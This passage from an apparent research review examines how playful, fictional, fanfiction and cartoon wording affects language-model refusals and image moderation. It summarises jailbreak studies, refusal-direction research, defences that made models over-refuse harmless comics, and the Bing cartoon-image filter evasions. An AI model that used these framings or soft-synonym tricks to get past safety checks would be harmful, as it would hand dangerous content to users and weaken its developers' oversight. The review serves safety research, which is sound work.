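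In the shed example, going from no story to a text story adds a fictional pretext but keeps the tone fairly plain. This comparison is the clearest evidence in these studies that a pretext can raise compliance without a playful tone. The change from the text story to the comic is harder to interpret because it adds cartoon drawings and switches from text to images at the same time. A version with photographs instead of cartoons would isolate the effect of the drawing style. The study also didn't vary humour or childlike language.

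### What the defences did to harmless requests

The 100 harmless goals show whether a story affects refusals in general or only refusals of harmful requests. Gemma 3 12B refused 28% of the harmless goals in at least one wording without a story, 8% with a text story and none with a comic, so it had become more willing to answer everything. Llama 3.2 Vision 11B refused more often with a story, rising from 8% without one to 29% with a text story and 13% with a comic.

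Tan, Hu and Lee then tried three defences:

- AdaShield adds an instruction to check the image and text for harm before answering.
- Attack-as-Defense adds a safety instruction too, and slightly alters the image.
- Self-reflection asks the model to review its own reply and rewrite it if it was harmful.

AdaShield and Attack-as-Defense greatly reduced harmful answers from most models, although Gemini 3 Pro Preview remained vulnerable. They also made models refuse harmless comics. For five models, the share of harmless goals refused in at least one comic rose by more than 80 percentage points. One of the five, Gemma 3 12B, had refused none before. Several smaller models refused a comic about how to introduce yourself. Much of the protection therefore came from making models more likely to refuse comics in general.

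The paper describes self-reflection as having little effect on harmless requests, but its figures for Gemma 3 12B don't fit this. Harmful compliance fell from 89.0% to 13.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 54.0%. For Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, harmful compliance fell from 86.0% to 54.0%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 13.0% to 27.0%. Only Qwen2.5-VL 7B became safer without refusing more harmless requests, and its rate of harmful answers was still 68.0%.

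The refusal figures are rough because the team counted refusals by searching the first sentence of each reply for set phrases. These phrases include "illegal" and "unethical", so a helpful answer that used either word in its first sentence would count as a refusal. The search would also miss a reply that continued the story for a sentence before refusing.

### Checking the graders by hand

Three automatic safety graders decided by majority vote which replies were harmful. Tan, Hu and Lee checked the majority vote against human labels for 2,869 replies, and the table shows the comparison. Two trained annotators labelled each reply, and a third person settled disagreements.

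| Replies to | Harmless replies that graders flagged | Harmful replies that graders missed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| Harmless goals | 23.4% | 42.2% |

Errors on harmless goals were more serious than these rates suggest, because the annotators found only 45 harmful replies out of 1,435. The graders flagged 352, and the error rates imply that only about 26 of those flags were correct. Among individual graders, the HarmBench grader flagged 43.7% of the harmless replies to harmless goals, while BeaverDam-7B flagged 8.9% but missed half of the harmful ones. In the examples the team examined, innocent replies with sexual vocabulary had triggered false alarms.

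Errors of this size are too small to explain Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rise, but they could matter for GPT-5 mini, whose rates for individual kinds of comic are mostly under 5%. They could also affect comics more than plain requests, because a harmless reply that plays along with the story is easier to misgrade than a flat refusal. The published error rates don't separate comics from plain requests, so we can't correct for this.

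### Twelve kinds of fanfiction

Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Voices Across Registers*, argue that register itself drives compliance with harmful requests. They used GPT-5.4-mini to turn 290 harmful requests into requests for scenes in twelve genres of fanfiction (amateur fiction about existing characters and worlds), including screenplay, letters and diaries, slow-burning romance and cosy coffee-shop stories. They sent these to six small open models and two larger ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

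The mean compliance rate was 73.1% for the fanfiction versions and 27.8% for six earlier jailbreak methods. Both figures are averages over single tries, so the comparison avoids the any-of-n problem. But it doesn't include plain requests, so the gap measures fanfiction's advantage over other jailbreaks rather than the effect of a change in register.

The gap also varied between models. Qwen3.5-9B gave harmful answers to 90.7% of the fanfiction requests and 15.3% of the others. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 56.7% and 53.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

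The fanfiction requests were longer than the earlier methods' prompts, so Luo and colleagues also tested those methods with prompts that GPT-5.4-mini had lengthened to match. On average across the eight models, fanfiction drew harmful answers 3.11 times as often as the earlier methods did at their original length, and 2.21 times as often as they did after lengthening. One earlier method, which uses a vivid narrative, came close to fanfiction's rate once its prompts were lengthened. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 36% to 66% on HarmBench, where fanfiction reached 74%, and from 42% to 72% on JailbreakBench, where it equaled fanfiction's rate.

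Next, the team paired each of the twelve genres with each of seven structures, making 84 combinations. Six structures came from the earlier methods, and the seventh was a fanfiction request with nothing added. The table gives mean compliance rates in per cent.

| Structure | Alone | Combined with fanfiction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | not tested | 76.9 |
| Vivid narrative | 39.4 | 83.4 |
| Unrestricted narrator | 14.3 | 75.2 |
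| Condensed escalation | 20.5 | 74.4 |
| Happy ending | 27.8 | 63.1 |
| Verse | 35.3 | 60.1 |
| Story within a story | 29.6 | 57.2 |

Combining fanfiction with an earlier method always produced a higher rate than the earlier method alone, by 1.7 to 5.3 times, but usually a lower rate than fanfiction alone. The vivid narrative was the only earlier method that raised fanfiction's rate. Luo and colleagues infer that register matters more than structure.

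### A scene in every condition

The crossed design can't show whether the fanfiction voice or the fictional pretext is responsible, because all 84 combinations, including the one with nothing added, include a request for a fictional scene. The experiment varies the kind of scene but never removes it, so the pretext could account for most of the effect in every combination. A request for the same scene in neutral prose would show how much the fanfiction voice adds to the pretext. To measure the effect of the voice alone, the same request could be made in a fanfiction voice without a scene.

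The twelve genres also differ in more than tone. Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the genre of a request and tested it on harmful goals absent from its training data. It was right 98.6% of the time when it used short sequences of letters, but only 38.6% of the time when it used features such as sentence length, punctuation and pronouns. Guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. The genres therefore differ mainly in vocabulary, and some of that vocabulary probably comes from the setting and plot, since a coffee-shop story mentions coffee whatever its tone. The most effective genre was screenplay, which is recognisable by its layout as much as by its voice.

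None of the genres is comic or childlike. The coffee-shop stories come closest to a cute tone, and their rate fell between that of screenplays, the highest, and enemies-to-lovers stories, the lowest. So even if tone explains the differences between genres, the study gives no sign that a gentle tone is especially effective.

A manual check suggests that the 73.1% figure is, if anything, too low. One member of the team read 200 replies without seeing the automatic graders' labels. Usable harmful content appeared in 99 of the 100 replies the graders had labeled harmful and in 48 of the 100 they had not. The sample covered the fanfiction genres, so it doesn't show whether the graders missed as much in replies to the earlier methods.

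A short safety reminder before each request cut the fanfiction rate from 73.1% to 33.7% and the earlier methods' rate from 27.8% to 8.0%. Luo and colleagues stress that fanfiction's relative advantage grew from about 3 times to about 6 times, although the gap narrowed from 45 to 26 percentage points. The reminder evidently works on fiction too. But the experiment used only harmful requests, so given the comic results, the reminder's effect on people who want an ordinary story would need checking.

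### Happy endings, folktales and scholarly tasks

*Dagger Behind Smile* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2025) comes nearer to testing tone, since it keeps the fictional pretext and changes the mood. The study put 520 harmful requests into a fictional set-up with and without a happy ending. The happy ending raised the compliance rate from 58.3% to 90.4% for GPT-4o, from 51.0% to 68.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 70.4% to 82.4% for a Gemini Pro model. Three smaller models were already above 93% without it. The models also classified fewer prompts as negative after the change in mood. For GPT-4o, the share fell from 100% to 17%.

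A happy ending changes a story's events as well as its mood. A model may be more lenient towards a story in which the wrongdoer loses, even if it is told grimly throughout. Changing the narrator's voice while keeping the plot the same would test tone better.

The effect may not be general either. In the crossed fanfiction design, requests with a happy ending drew harmful answers less often than requests with nothing added (63.1% versus 76.9%). Estimates of the method's overall strength also differ. On Llama 3.1 8B, Song and colleagues report a compliance rate of 95.4%, while Luo and colleagues found 28% on HarmBench for their version of the method. The requests, graders and exact prompts all differed, so neither figure is a reliable guide to how this model responds to cheerful fiction.

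*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* changes even more variables at once. The researchers wrote 40 cyberpunk stories containing harmful goals and asked 26 models to analyse their plots using folklorist Vladimir Propp's scheme for folktales. The average compliance rate was 71.3%, although the paper's captions are inconsistent about whether this covers all 40 stories or only the ten most effective. The researchers had predicted that the tales would draw more harmful answers than direct requests or ordinary fiction with the same goals, but they report no results for either. They acknowledge that style, fiction and the analytical task interact. Cyberpunk is also a dark genre, so the stories resemble children's folktales in plot scheme but not in tone.

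The humanities benchmark by Galisai and colleagues includes tales of this kind among its five styles, and its results suggest that a prompt can mislead a model without telling a story. The most effective style imitated medieval theological argument, at 64.7%, and the least effective was the stream-of-consciousness memoir, at 36.8%. But each style came with its own analytical task, so the 28-point gap could reflect the tasks. Breaking each style into parts would help. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* separates a poem's sound, vocabulary, syntax, structure and meaning, and researchers could separate a story's plot from its voice in the same way.

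### The versions that remain untested

Of the four versions of the shed request, researchers have tested the flat question thoroughly because it is the usual baseline. The text stories in ComicJailbreak are a reasonable test of the flat request with a fictional pretext, though only on three small models and with an added instruction to complete the work.

Studies have only partly tested playful requests that have no story. Cisneros-Velarde's joking passages come closest, but they contain hints of secrecy, and some include talking animals. Larger test sets don't fill the gap. SORRY-Bench, which tests refusals, rewords requests in 19 ways, listed in *PsychoSafe* (2026). It separates slang and dialect from role play, so it distinguishes a request's style from its pretext, but none of the 19 ways is playful or childlike.

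None of these studies tests a playful request with a fictional pretext like the shed example's, a bedtime story in a childlike voice. The comics have cartoon drawings and the happy endings have a positive mood, but neither study varied the narrator's voice. A full comparison would also need to put the same requests through all four versions, which none of these studies did.

Of the two playful versions, the one without a story would probably show the effect of tone more clearly. For 96% of the goals, Gemma 3 12B gave a harmful answer in at least one plainly told story, so a playful tone could hardly have raised that rate. Its rate without a story was 43%, which leaves room for tone to make a difference.

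## Why wording style reaches the refusal decision

If tone affects refusals even without a story, the cause probably lies in how models learn to refuse. Researchers have proposed three explanations. Safety training may include too few examples in some styles. Models may have learned that certain styles usually come with harmless requests. Or restyling may remove the hazardous words that set off a refusal, in which case tone itself matters little. All three could be partly right, but only the first two imply that a cute tone would reduce refusals when the request keeps its blunt words.

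### Gaps in safety training

In 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt suggested two reasons why safety training fails, and later researchers still use their terms. The first is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from a wide range of text, including verse, slang and nursery tales, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller and more uniform set of examples. It may therefore understand and answer an oddly worded request that it would refuse if worded plainly. The second is competing objectives, meaning that training to follow instructions can conflict with training to refuse. A playful request could involve both, since nursery language may be rare in safety data and an invitation to play along is also an instruction.

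*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* applies this to verse, arguing that poems are common in the text that models first learn from and rare in safety data. It adds that both of the 2023 reasons probably operate at once. Bisconti and colleagues likewise concluded from their poetry results that surface form alone can take a request outside what refusal training covered. These interpretations are based on compliance rates, not on a count of the poems in any developer's safety data. Most developers keep that data private, so direct evidence is scarce.

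### Styles that usually come with harmless requests

A model could also learn the wrong lesson from plentiful data. If nearly every request for a poem in its training data is harmless, it may start to treat the poem format as a sign that the request is safe. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) call this superficial style alignment, in which the model picks up the style of its training examples without the principles behind safe answers.

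Researchers took 2,134 harmful requests from seven public collections and had GPT-4o reduce each one to a phrase naming the harmful aim, using only words from the original. Whatever GPT-4o removed, such as an instruction to write a list or an article, counted as style wording. They sent both versions to 36 models, and 32 gave harmful answers more often when the style wording was present. The increase was largest for Mistral's models and smallest for the Gemma and Llama families, where the rate sometimes fell.

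Removing the style wording may leave no request at all, which is a weakness of this design. In the shed example, "write a list of ways to open a padlocked shed" would become "open a padlocked shed", and a chatbot might ask what the person wants to know. That reply would count as safe even if the model had detected no harm. Turning a fragment into a request may therefore explain some of the difference between the two versions, but not all of it, because the paper describes a model that refused a fragment outright and answered the full version.

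A smaller test helps to show how much the fragments matter. Xiao and colleagues chose 50 of the reduced phrases and added six styles to each. Averaged over the 36 models, the compliance rate rose by these amounts:

| Style requested | Rise in compliance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| List | 1.5 |
| Computer code | 3.5 |
| Legal document | 5.1 |
| Poem | 10.2 |
| News story | 13.4 |
| Shakespearean English | 28.7 |

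This test starts from fragments too. But asking for a list also turns a fragment into a request, and it had about a twentieth of the effect of asking for Shakespearean English. The choice of style evidently matters much more than completing the sentence. Shakespearean English is the closest of the six to a playful register, and it raised compliance in 31 of the 36 models.

All six styles specify how the model should write its answer. The joking passages in the humour study changed the style of the message itself, which is closer to this report's question. The styles of message and answer often match, since the models in that study tended to answer jokes with jokes, but a childlike question is not necessarily a request for a childlike reply.

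To find out why style wording had this effect, Xiao and colleagues examined attention, the weights a model gives to earlier words as it processes text. Models that gave relatively more attention to the style wording tended to show a larger rise in harmful answers (rank correlation 0.456, where 1 is a perfect match). This is moderate evidence at best, because many of the models belong to the same few families. Mistral's models were high on both measures and Gemma's were low on both, so some other difference between families could produce the correlation.

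The OLMo models allow a more direct check because their training data is public. The two-word sequences in style wording that led to harmful answers were more common in that data than those in style wording that didn't. This fits the idea that familiar, harmless-sounding instructions make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request.

### Training a model on lists and poems

Xiao and colleagues then created the link on purpose. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions, either all asking for lists or all asking for poems, and tested it on harmful requests in several styles. Compliance rose in every style, as it often does after further training on harmless data, but it rose most when the harmful requests matched the training style. Reworded requests for lists had a similar effect, so the model had not just memorised an opening phrase.

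The paper's remedy, SafeStyle, adds to the training data 50 harmful requests with refusals, rewritten in the same style as the harmless instructions. The next table shows the percentage-point change in Llama 3.1 8B's compliance rate after training on 10,000 harmless instructions in a single style, which the harmful test requests also used.

| Style | No safety examples | Safety examples in mixed styles | SafeStyle |
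|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Computer code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

The middle column shows that refusal carries over considerably between styles. Safety examples in mixed styles removed most of the rise for legal documents and all of it for lists. They worked least well for poems, where more than a third of the rise remained. Two other models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, also stayed more compliant with harmful poem requests until the safety examples matched the style.

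SafeStyle achieved this without making Llama overcautious about poems in general. In an automatic comparison of answer quality on ordinary poem requests, Llama improved by 16.6 points with SafeStyle and 16.8 without any safety examples. This is a better result than the comic defences produced, though the ordinary requests were not chosen to resemble harmful ones.

Adding safety examples in the matching style would help under either explanation, because it both fills a gap in coverage and breaks the link between the style and harmlessness. The effect of training on harmless poems, before those examples were added, is more informative. It removed no refusals from the earlier safety data, yet it weakened refusals of harmful poem requests in particular, as we would expect if the model had learned to associate poems with harmlessness.

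Xiao and colleagues did not train a model on cute or childlike requests. Requests for children's stories could plausibly have the same effect, since most people who make them want something harmless. But a training set entirely in one style exposes a model to that style much more than normal training would.

### When restyling removes the hazardous words

The remaining explanation is that the chatbot reacts to particular words, which would undermine the claim that register affects harm judgments. Verse and cute writing both tend to replace blunt words with softer ones. A playful version of the shed request might say "coax the little lock" instead of "break the lock". If the chatbot refused only the plain version, the reason could be the word "break", and it might also have accepted a dull sentence that used "coax".

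Biber and Conrad's definition of register includes word choice, so an effect of this kind would still be an effect of wording. It would have little to do with playfulness, though, because a bureaucratic euphemism would work as well as baby talk.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, the study that compared verse with prose on Qwen3-14B. In 30 pairs, the researchers removed devices such as rhyme, metre and alliteration from the poems and added them to the prose. On average, changing one device altered the safety of the reply in about 16% of cases. Adding rhyme turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but the researchers traced all seven to vocabulary, because the rhymes had required synonyms for hazardous words.

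The paper then tested vocabulary directly. Putting the hazardous words back into the poems and taking them out of the prose changed the safety of the replies, but exchanging moderately neutral words did not. The paper attributes the harmful answers to softer vocabulary combined with an accumulation of unusual features, since no single poetic device was necessary or sufficient. Thirty pairs on one model are too little evidence to determine how much each part contributes.

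The same study tested whether Qwen3-14B failed to distinguish verse from prose. The researchers summarised the model's attention to each prompt as 72 numbers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on them. The probe distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Within either format, it predicted whether the reply would be safe with only about 66% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. The model therefore processes verse differently from prose, but that difference is of little use for predicting which poems it will refuse.

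Both figures need some caution. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, and punctuation was among the strongest cues, so the poems and prose may have been easy to tell apart. The low accuracy on safety may mean only that the relevant information lies in parts of the model other than attention.

Training can tie refusals to particular words. Kim and Kim built training sets in which the stock refusal phrase appeared only in replies to harmful requests containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, such as ones about photography, compared with 88% when no training reply included the phrase. It answered harmless questions about drugs, killing and stealing at nearly the same rate in both cases. The drop for "shoot" is only eight questions, since each word had 50. But the chosen word also had the largest drop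 in the other versions, except for "money", where the model answered fewer questions whichever word was chosen.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that, besides hazardous words, models learn to refuse in response to harmless material that accompanied harmful content in training, such as ordinary events and phrases that ask for help. A playful version of a request could avoid some of these cues even if it kept every blunt word, because it would no longer sound like a plain request for instructions.

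Some evidence, however, suggests that refusal doesn't depend much on trigger words. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports that one small model refused plainly harmful requests just as often without trigger words, and that another refused them 7 percentage points less often. The harm in those requests was still plain, so a missing trigger word may matter more when the rest of the wording is indirect too.

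### Changing a single word

*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) separated vocabulary from tone more cleanly by changing one word at a time. The study tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters and counted explicit refusals.

A single word can change how often models refuse a harmful request. Adding an irrelevant hazardous word to the end of the request made all eight models tested refuse more often, by 10 to 49 percentage points. One model could usually pick out the word that didn't belong when asked in a separate chat, but the word still made it refuse more often. Replacing the most alarming word in a harmful request with a milder synonym lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points.

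Swapping in milder synonyms reduced refusals but raised the measured harmfulness of the replies by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. For about a quarter of the harmful requests, no milder synonym kept the meaning, so anyone rewriting those in a cute style would have to keep the blunt word or ask for something else.

The study also includes the closest test so far of a cute request that keeps its blunt words. Zhang and colleagues measured how each of 71,583 words, added to the end of a request, shifted the internal state of Qwen3.5-4B towards or away from refusal. The words that shifted it furthest away were mostly names for styles of language, including "poetic", "sassy" and "whimsical". They then added ten such words to 96 harmful requests, leaving the rest of each request unchanged. The refusal rate was 18.6 points lower than with neutral words of the same length.

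Missing trigger words can't explain that fall, because every hazardous word was still there. A hint of fiction doesn't seem to explain it either. The researchers also tested hand-picked words that suggested fiction, and these lowered refusals by only 2.9 points, which could be chance. This suggests that a word for a tone can affect refusals in a way that a word for fiction can't. It doesn't conflict with the large effect of stories in ComicJailbreak, because a single word is hardly a fictional pretext.

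It is less clear how far this applies to playful requests. The 18.6 points are an average over ten words on one small model, so we don't know the effect of "whimsical" alone. The words also told the model how to write its reply, as Xiao and colleagues' styles did. Qwen3.5-4B generally used the requested style, and a whimsical reply to a harmful request may contain nothing anyone could use.

### Recognising harm and answering anyway

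When a playful request gets a harmful answer, the model may have misjudged the request, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. We often can't tell which from the reply alone, so researchers have looked for evidence inside the model.

A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Researchers can average these numbers over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is called a direction, and shifting the model's numbers along it can change what the model does. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found such a direction in each of 13 open models, and removing it made them much less likely to refuse harmful requests. This result alone doesn't show that the direction is the model's sense of harm.

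Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent harm along a different direction from refusal. They gave models harmless requests and asked whether each one could cause harm. Pushing the model along the harm direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though the same push made the model refuse when it was given the request alone. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal largely intact, so those models still in some sense represented the requests as harmful when they answered them.

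Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the pattern depends on the type of jailbreak. They measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B just before the model began to reply:

| Type of jailbreak | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Strong | Suppressed |
| Rewriting the meaning of the request | Suppressed | Active |
| Disguising the request as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

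In the middle row, the model answered harmfully even though its refusal signal was active, which is a reason not to read too much into these signals. With persona and rewritten requests, both signals became strong again during the reply, but the model had already begun to answer and continued.

None of these experiments used playful language, so applying their results to it is guesswork. Playful requests may get past refusal in two different ways. Adding jokes around a request leaves its harmful wording unchanged, much as a persona does, so the model might recognise the harm and answer anyway. Rewriting the request itself in cute, soft words is more like the rewritten requests in these experiments, where the model missed the harm at first.

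*HARC* describes a defence that trains a model so that its harm and refusal signals rise together. On average, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with jailbreaks by a factor of 4.67, though some of that reduction may come from the ordinary refusals also used in training. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes a detector that reads the harm signal directly. On the Qwen2 model, it was 75% accurate on harmful requests phrased as persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. A detector like this could catch a playful request that triggers the harm signal, but would probably miss one that the model misjudges as harmless.

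Older work suggests that misjudging harm only partly explains why jailbreaks succeed. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied 25 kinds of jailbreak on four models. Effective jailbreaks usually lowered the harm signal, but how much they lowered it had no clear relationship with how often they worked.

### A cute request with its blunt words intact

Comparing a plain, blunt request with three altered versions of it can distinguish the three explanations. This table shows the change in harmful answers that each explanation predicts if it alone applies.

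| Altered version | Gaps in safety training | Style linked with harmlessness | Missing trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cute, blunt words kept | Rise, if cute requests are rare in safety data | Rise | Little change |
| Plain, soft words | Little change | Little change | Rise |
| Grim and unfamiliar, blunt words kept | Rise | Little change | Little change |

The humour study came close to testing the top row, because it added joking passages without changing the wording of each request. Missing trigger words therefore can't explain why Gemma 3 27B gave harmful answers to so many more of those requests, although the hints of secrecy might explain some of the increase.

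In the emoji experiments, which relate to the middle row, hiding the hazardous words usually had a larger effect than adding playful decoration, so trigger words matter as well.

Evidence on the bottom row is more limited. In Panda and Rai's comparison of tones, models gave far fewer harmful answers to threatening requests than to kind ones. If an unusual tone were enough to get past a model's refusals, threats should have worked about as well as kindness. This favours the explanation that models learn to associate friendly styles with harmless requests. However, safety data may well contain many threatening messages already, because much of it comes from people trying to provoke the model, and that could also explain the result.

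A learned link between wording style and refusal should also make models more willing to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. Zhang and colleagues found this in Qwen3.5-4B, where the same ten register words lowered refusals by 30.0 points for such requests and by 18.6 points for harmful ones.

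## Cartoon styles in image generation and image moderation

Style can affect moderation at more points in an image system than in a text model, because image systems usually check both the prompt and the finished picture. A vision model (one that takes pictures as input) may also have to decide whether an uploaded picture is unsafe without a prompt. Asking for a cartoon adds one word to the prompt but changes almost everything about how the picture looks, so a cartoon could pass one of these checks and fail another.

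### Children's characters on Bing and in Meta's stickers

The best-known failures date from October 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Image Creator had just begun using OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. Users made pictures of SpongeBob flying a plane into the World Trade Center and of Mario and Goofy at the January 6th insurrection. Reporters at Vice easily made more, including Mickey Mouse with a rifle and Lego characters plotting a murder. A new sticker generator in Meta's Messenger apparently drew Mickey Mouse with a bloody knife and the video-game character Waluigi with a gun.

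The reporting suggests that these pictures got through because their prompts avoided blocked words, rather than because the filters misclassified them as children's entertainment. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) describes two checks on Bing, the first of which seemed to compare the prompt with a list of forbidden words. Bing refused some of the best-known names connected with Nazi Germany but often accepted more obscure ones. MobileSyrup reported the same pattern for the September 11 attacks, where Bing blocked the obvious terms but accepted a general description of the scene.

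The method also worked without a cartoon character. MobileSyrup mentions similar results with Walter White, from the live-action series *Breaking Bad*. According to 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images*, a guide shared on the forum 4chan included the same scene with a human figure, apparently made in the same way. Bellingcat also found 4chan users making photorealistic antisemitic caricatures with Bing. Most of these cases share indirect wording rather than a cartoon style.

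A word list explains why Bing accepted the prompts, but not why the pictures then passed its image check. Style probably made little difference for the plane and the towers, because that scene has no blood or nudity in any style. It may have mattered more for the bloody knife, since a filter might well react more strongly to a photograph of a man holding one than to a cartoon. But the reporters did not compare a cartoon and a photograph of the same scene, so we can't tell from these incidents whether cartoon style helped the pictures pass.

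Microsoft responded by blocking more prompts, according to the OECD's *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. The database is inconsistent about whether the pictures caused harm. It classed one news report about them as an incident, meaning harm had occurred, and another as a hazard, meaning harm was only possible.

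Microsoft later briefly blocked the word "Disney", a move 404 Media linked to fake film posters carrying Disney's logo. A refusal to draw Mickey Mouse may therefore be more about copyright than violence, so a fair test of cartoon style would need invented characters.

### Checking the words and checking the picture

Cartoon style can affect the picture check only if the prompt check lets the request through. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of check on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator. Without a filter, 79.0% of prompts produced at least one risky picture in two tries, averaged across 14 risk categories. Checking prompts against a word list reduced this to 11.9%, while two picture filters reduced it only to 66.2% and 51.0%.

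The word list had an advantage because the researchers wrote it for these categories after finding that existing lists missed too much. It did much worse against prompts that an algorithm had altered to avoid its words, which is roughly what Bing's users did by hand.

The picture filters failed partly because each covers only some kinds of harm. One reduced the rate of explicit sexual pictures from 97.6% to 17.2%, but the rate of pictures of weapons and conflict only from 84.6% to 81.6%. The other was much better on weapons and worse on sexual pictures. If a violent cartoon got past a filter designed for nudity, its style would probably not be the reason. The study's "cartoon" category covers copyrighted characters and doesn't compare drawing styles.

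The balance between the two checks is reversed in a newer system. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test with 685 generated pictures that broke the company's rules. The prompt check caught 77.2% of them, the picture check caught 87.3%, and together they caught 96.1%. These figures imply that the picture check caught 129 pictures, or about 19%, that the prompt check missed. Style could plausibly matter most for pictures like these, because blocking them depended entirely on the picture check's judgment. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 685 were drawings.

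Artistic framing can also get restricted pictures past both checks. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) presented restricted content as fine art to four systems and succeeded in 59.67% of attempts on Qwen, 62.00% on Gemini, 66.67% on Sora and 69.33% on Grok. An attempt counted as a success only if a restricted picture passed every check, so the figures don't show which check was more lenient.

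The study doesn't report how often plain requests succeeded on the same four systems, so these rates have no baseline. The rates may also not be based on the 150 attempts the paper gives for each kind of framing, because 59.67% of 150 is not a whole number.

The number of pictures generated also affects the success rate. In a separate test on Stable Diffusion, artistic framing got past one safety checker 34.76% of the time with a single picture, and 63.41% of the time with four pictures when only one had to get through.

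It's unclear how far this applies to cartoons. The study's artistic prompts referred to well-known artworks and traditions, and developers may deliberately allow more nudity in a classical scene than in a snapshot. They have no similar reason to be lenient about a cartoon of the same subject. The artistic framing also changed the content of the request, not just its style.

A fictional setting can weaken moderation checks even when the drawing style stays the same. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that testers of the company's first video generator could obtain sexual content more easily with science-fiction or fantasy settings, until OpenAI added further safeguards. Medical settings had the same effect, so the prompts may have worked because they gave a plausible reason for the content, rather than because they were fanciful.

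### Repainting unsafe photographs

To isolate style, researchers need to show a classifier the same scene in two styles. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *UnsafeBench*, although the classifiers they tested are now old. They started with 40 realistic pictures from the web, 20 sexual and 20 violent, that the classifiers had correctly identified as unsafe. They used an image generator to repaint each one in the style of an oil painting at six strengths. They then checked the results and discarded those whose content had changed, which left 17 originals and their variations.

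As the painted style became stronger, the three classifiers generally recognised fewer of the pictures as unsafe. This is fairly direct evidence that style can alter a harm judgment about a picture. However, the sample was only 17 pictures, and the classifiers had been right about every original, so any edit that changed their verdicts would have lowered their accuracy. Editing the originals into slightly different photographs would have shown how much of the decline came from the editing alone.

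Qu and colleagues also arranged the pictures in grids, and the classifiers again became less accurate as the grids grew. Since a grid is not an artistic style, accuracy may have dropped in both cases because the pictures differed from the training data. All three classifiers had been trained only on real-world pictures.

A larger comparison in the same study supports this explanation. The table gives scores for recognising sexual pictures. A perfect score is 1, and misses and false alarms both lower it.

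| Classifier | Type | Real-world pictures | AI-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW_Detector | Trained on real-world pictures | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Trained on real-world pictures | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | Trained on AI-generated pictures | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V | General vision model | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| LLaVA | General vision model | 0.674 | 0.866 |

The classifiers trained on real-world pictures did worse on AI-generated ones, while the classifier trained on AI-generated pictures did better on them. Qu and colleagues examined the mistakes and found that the classifiers often missed AI-generated nudity in an artistic style but rarely missed realistic nudity. The table doesn't isolate the effect of style, because the two sets contained different scenes and many AI-generated pictures are photorealistic. LLaVA also did better on the AI-generated pictures, so they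 were not harder for every model to judge.

Qu and colleagues then trained their own classifier, PerspectiveVision, on many AI-generated pictures as well as real-world ones. It scored highest on five outside image collections. The remedy resembles SafeStyle, which added refusals in the same style as a text model's other training examples. In both cases the developers filled a gap in the training data, and neither result suggests that a model must stay bad at judging an unfamiliar style.

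In a footnote, Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe in an artistic form, but they chose to label pictures by content and intention, whatever the style. Under this rule, a classifier that deliberately accepted a painted nude would be counted as wrong, even though many museums display such paintings. The same problem arises in deciding whether violence is less harmful when it is drawn. The experiment shows that verdicts changed with style, but whether every change was a mistake depends on the labelling rule.

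The annotators didn't always agree about the labels, either. Their agreement across the whole collection was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Newer classifiers and cartoon pictures

Some newer classifiers have explicit rules about cartoons. *SafeVision* (2025) describes an image moderation model that has a separate class for cartoon and animated images with adult content. Under this scheme, turning a sexual photograph into a cartoon changes its label but doesn't make it acceptable. We can't tell from the rule alone how often the classifier follows it.

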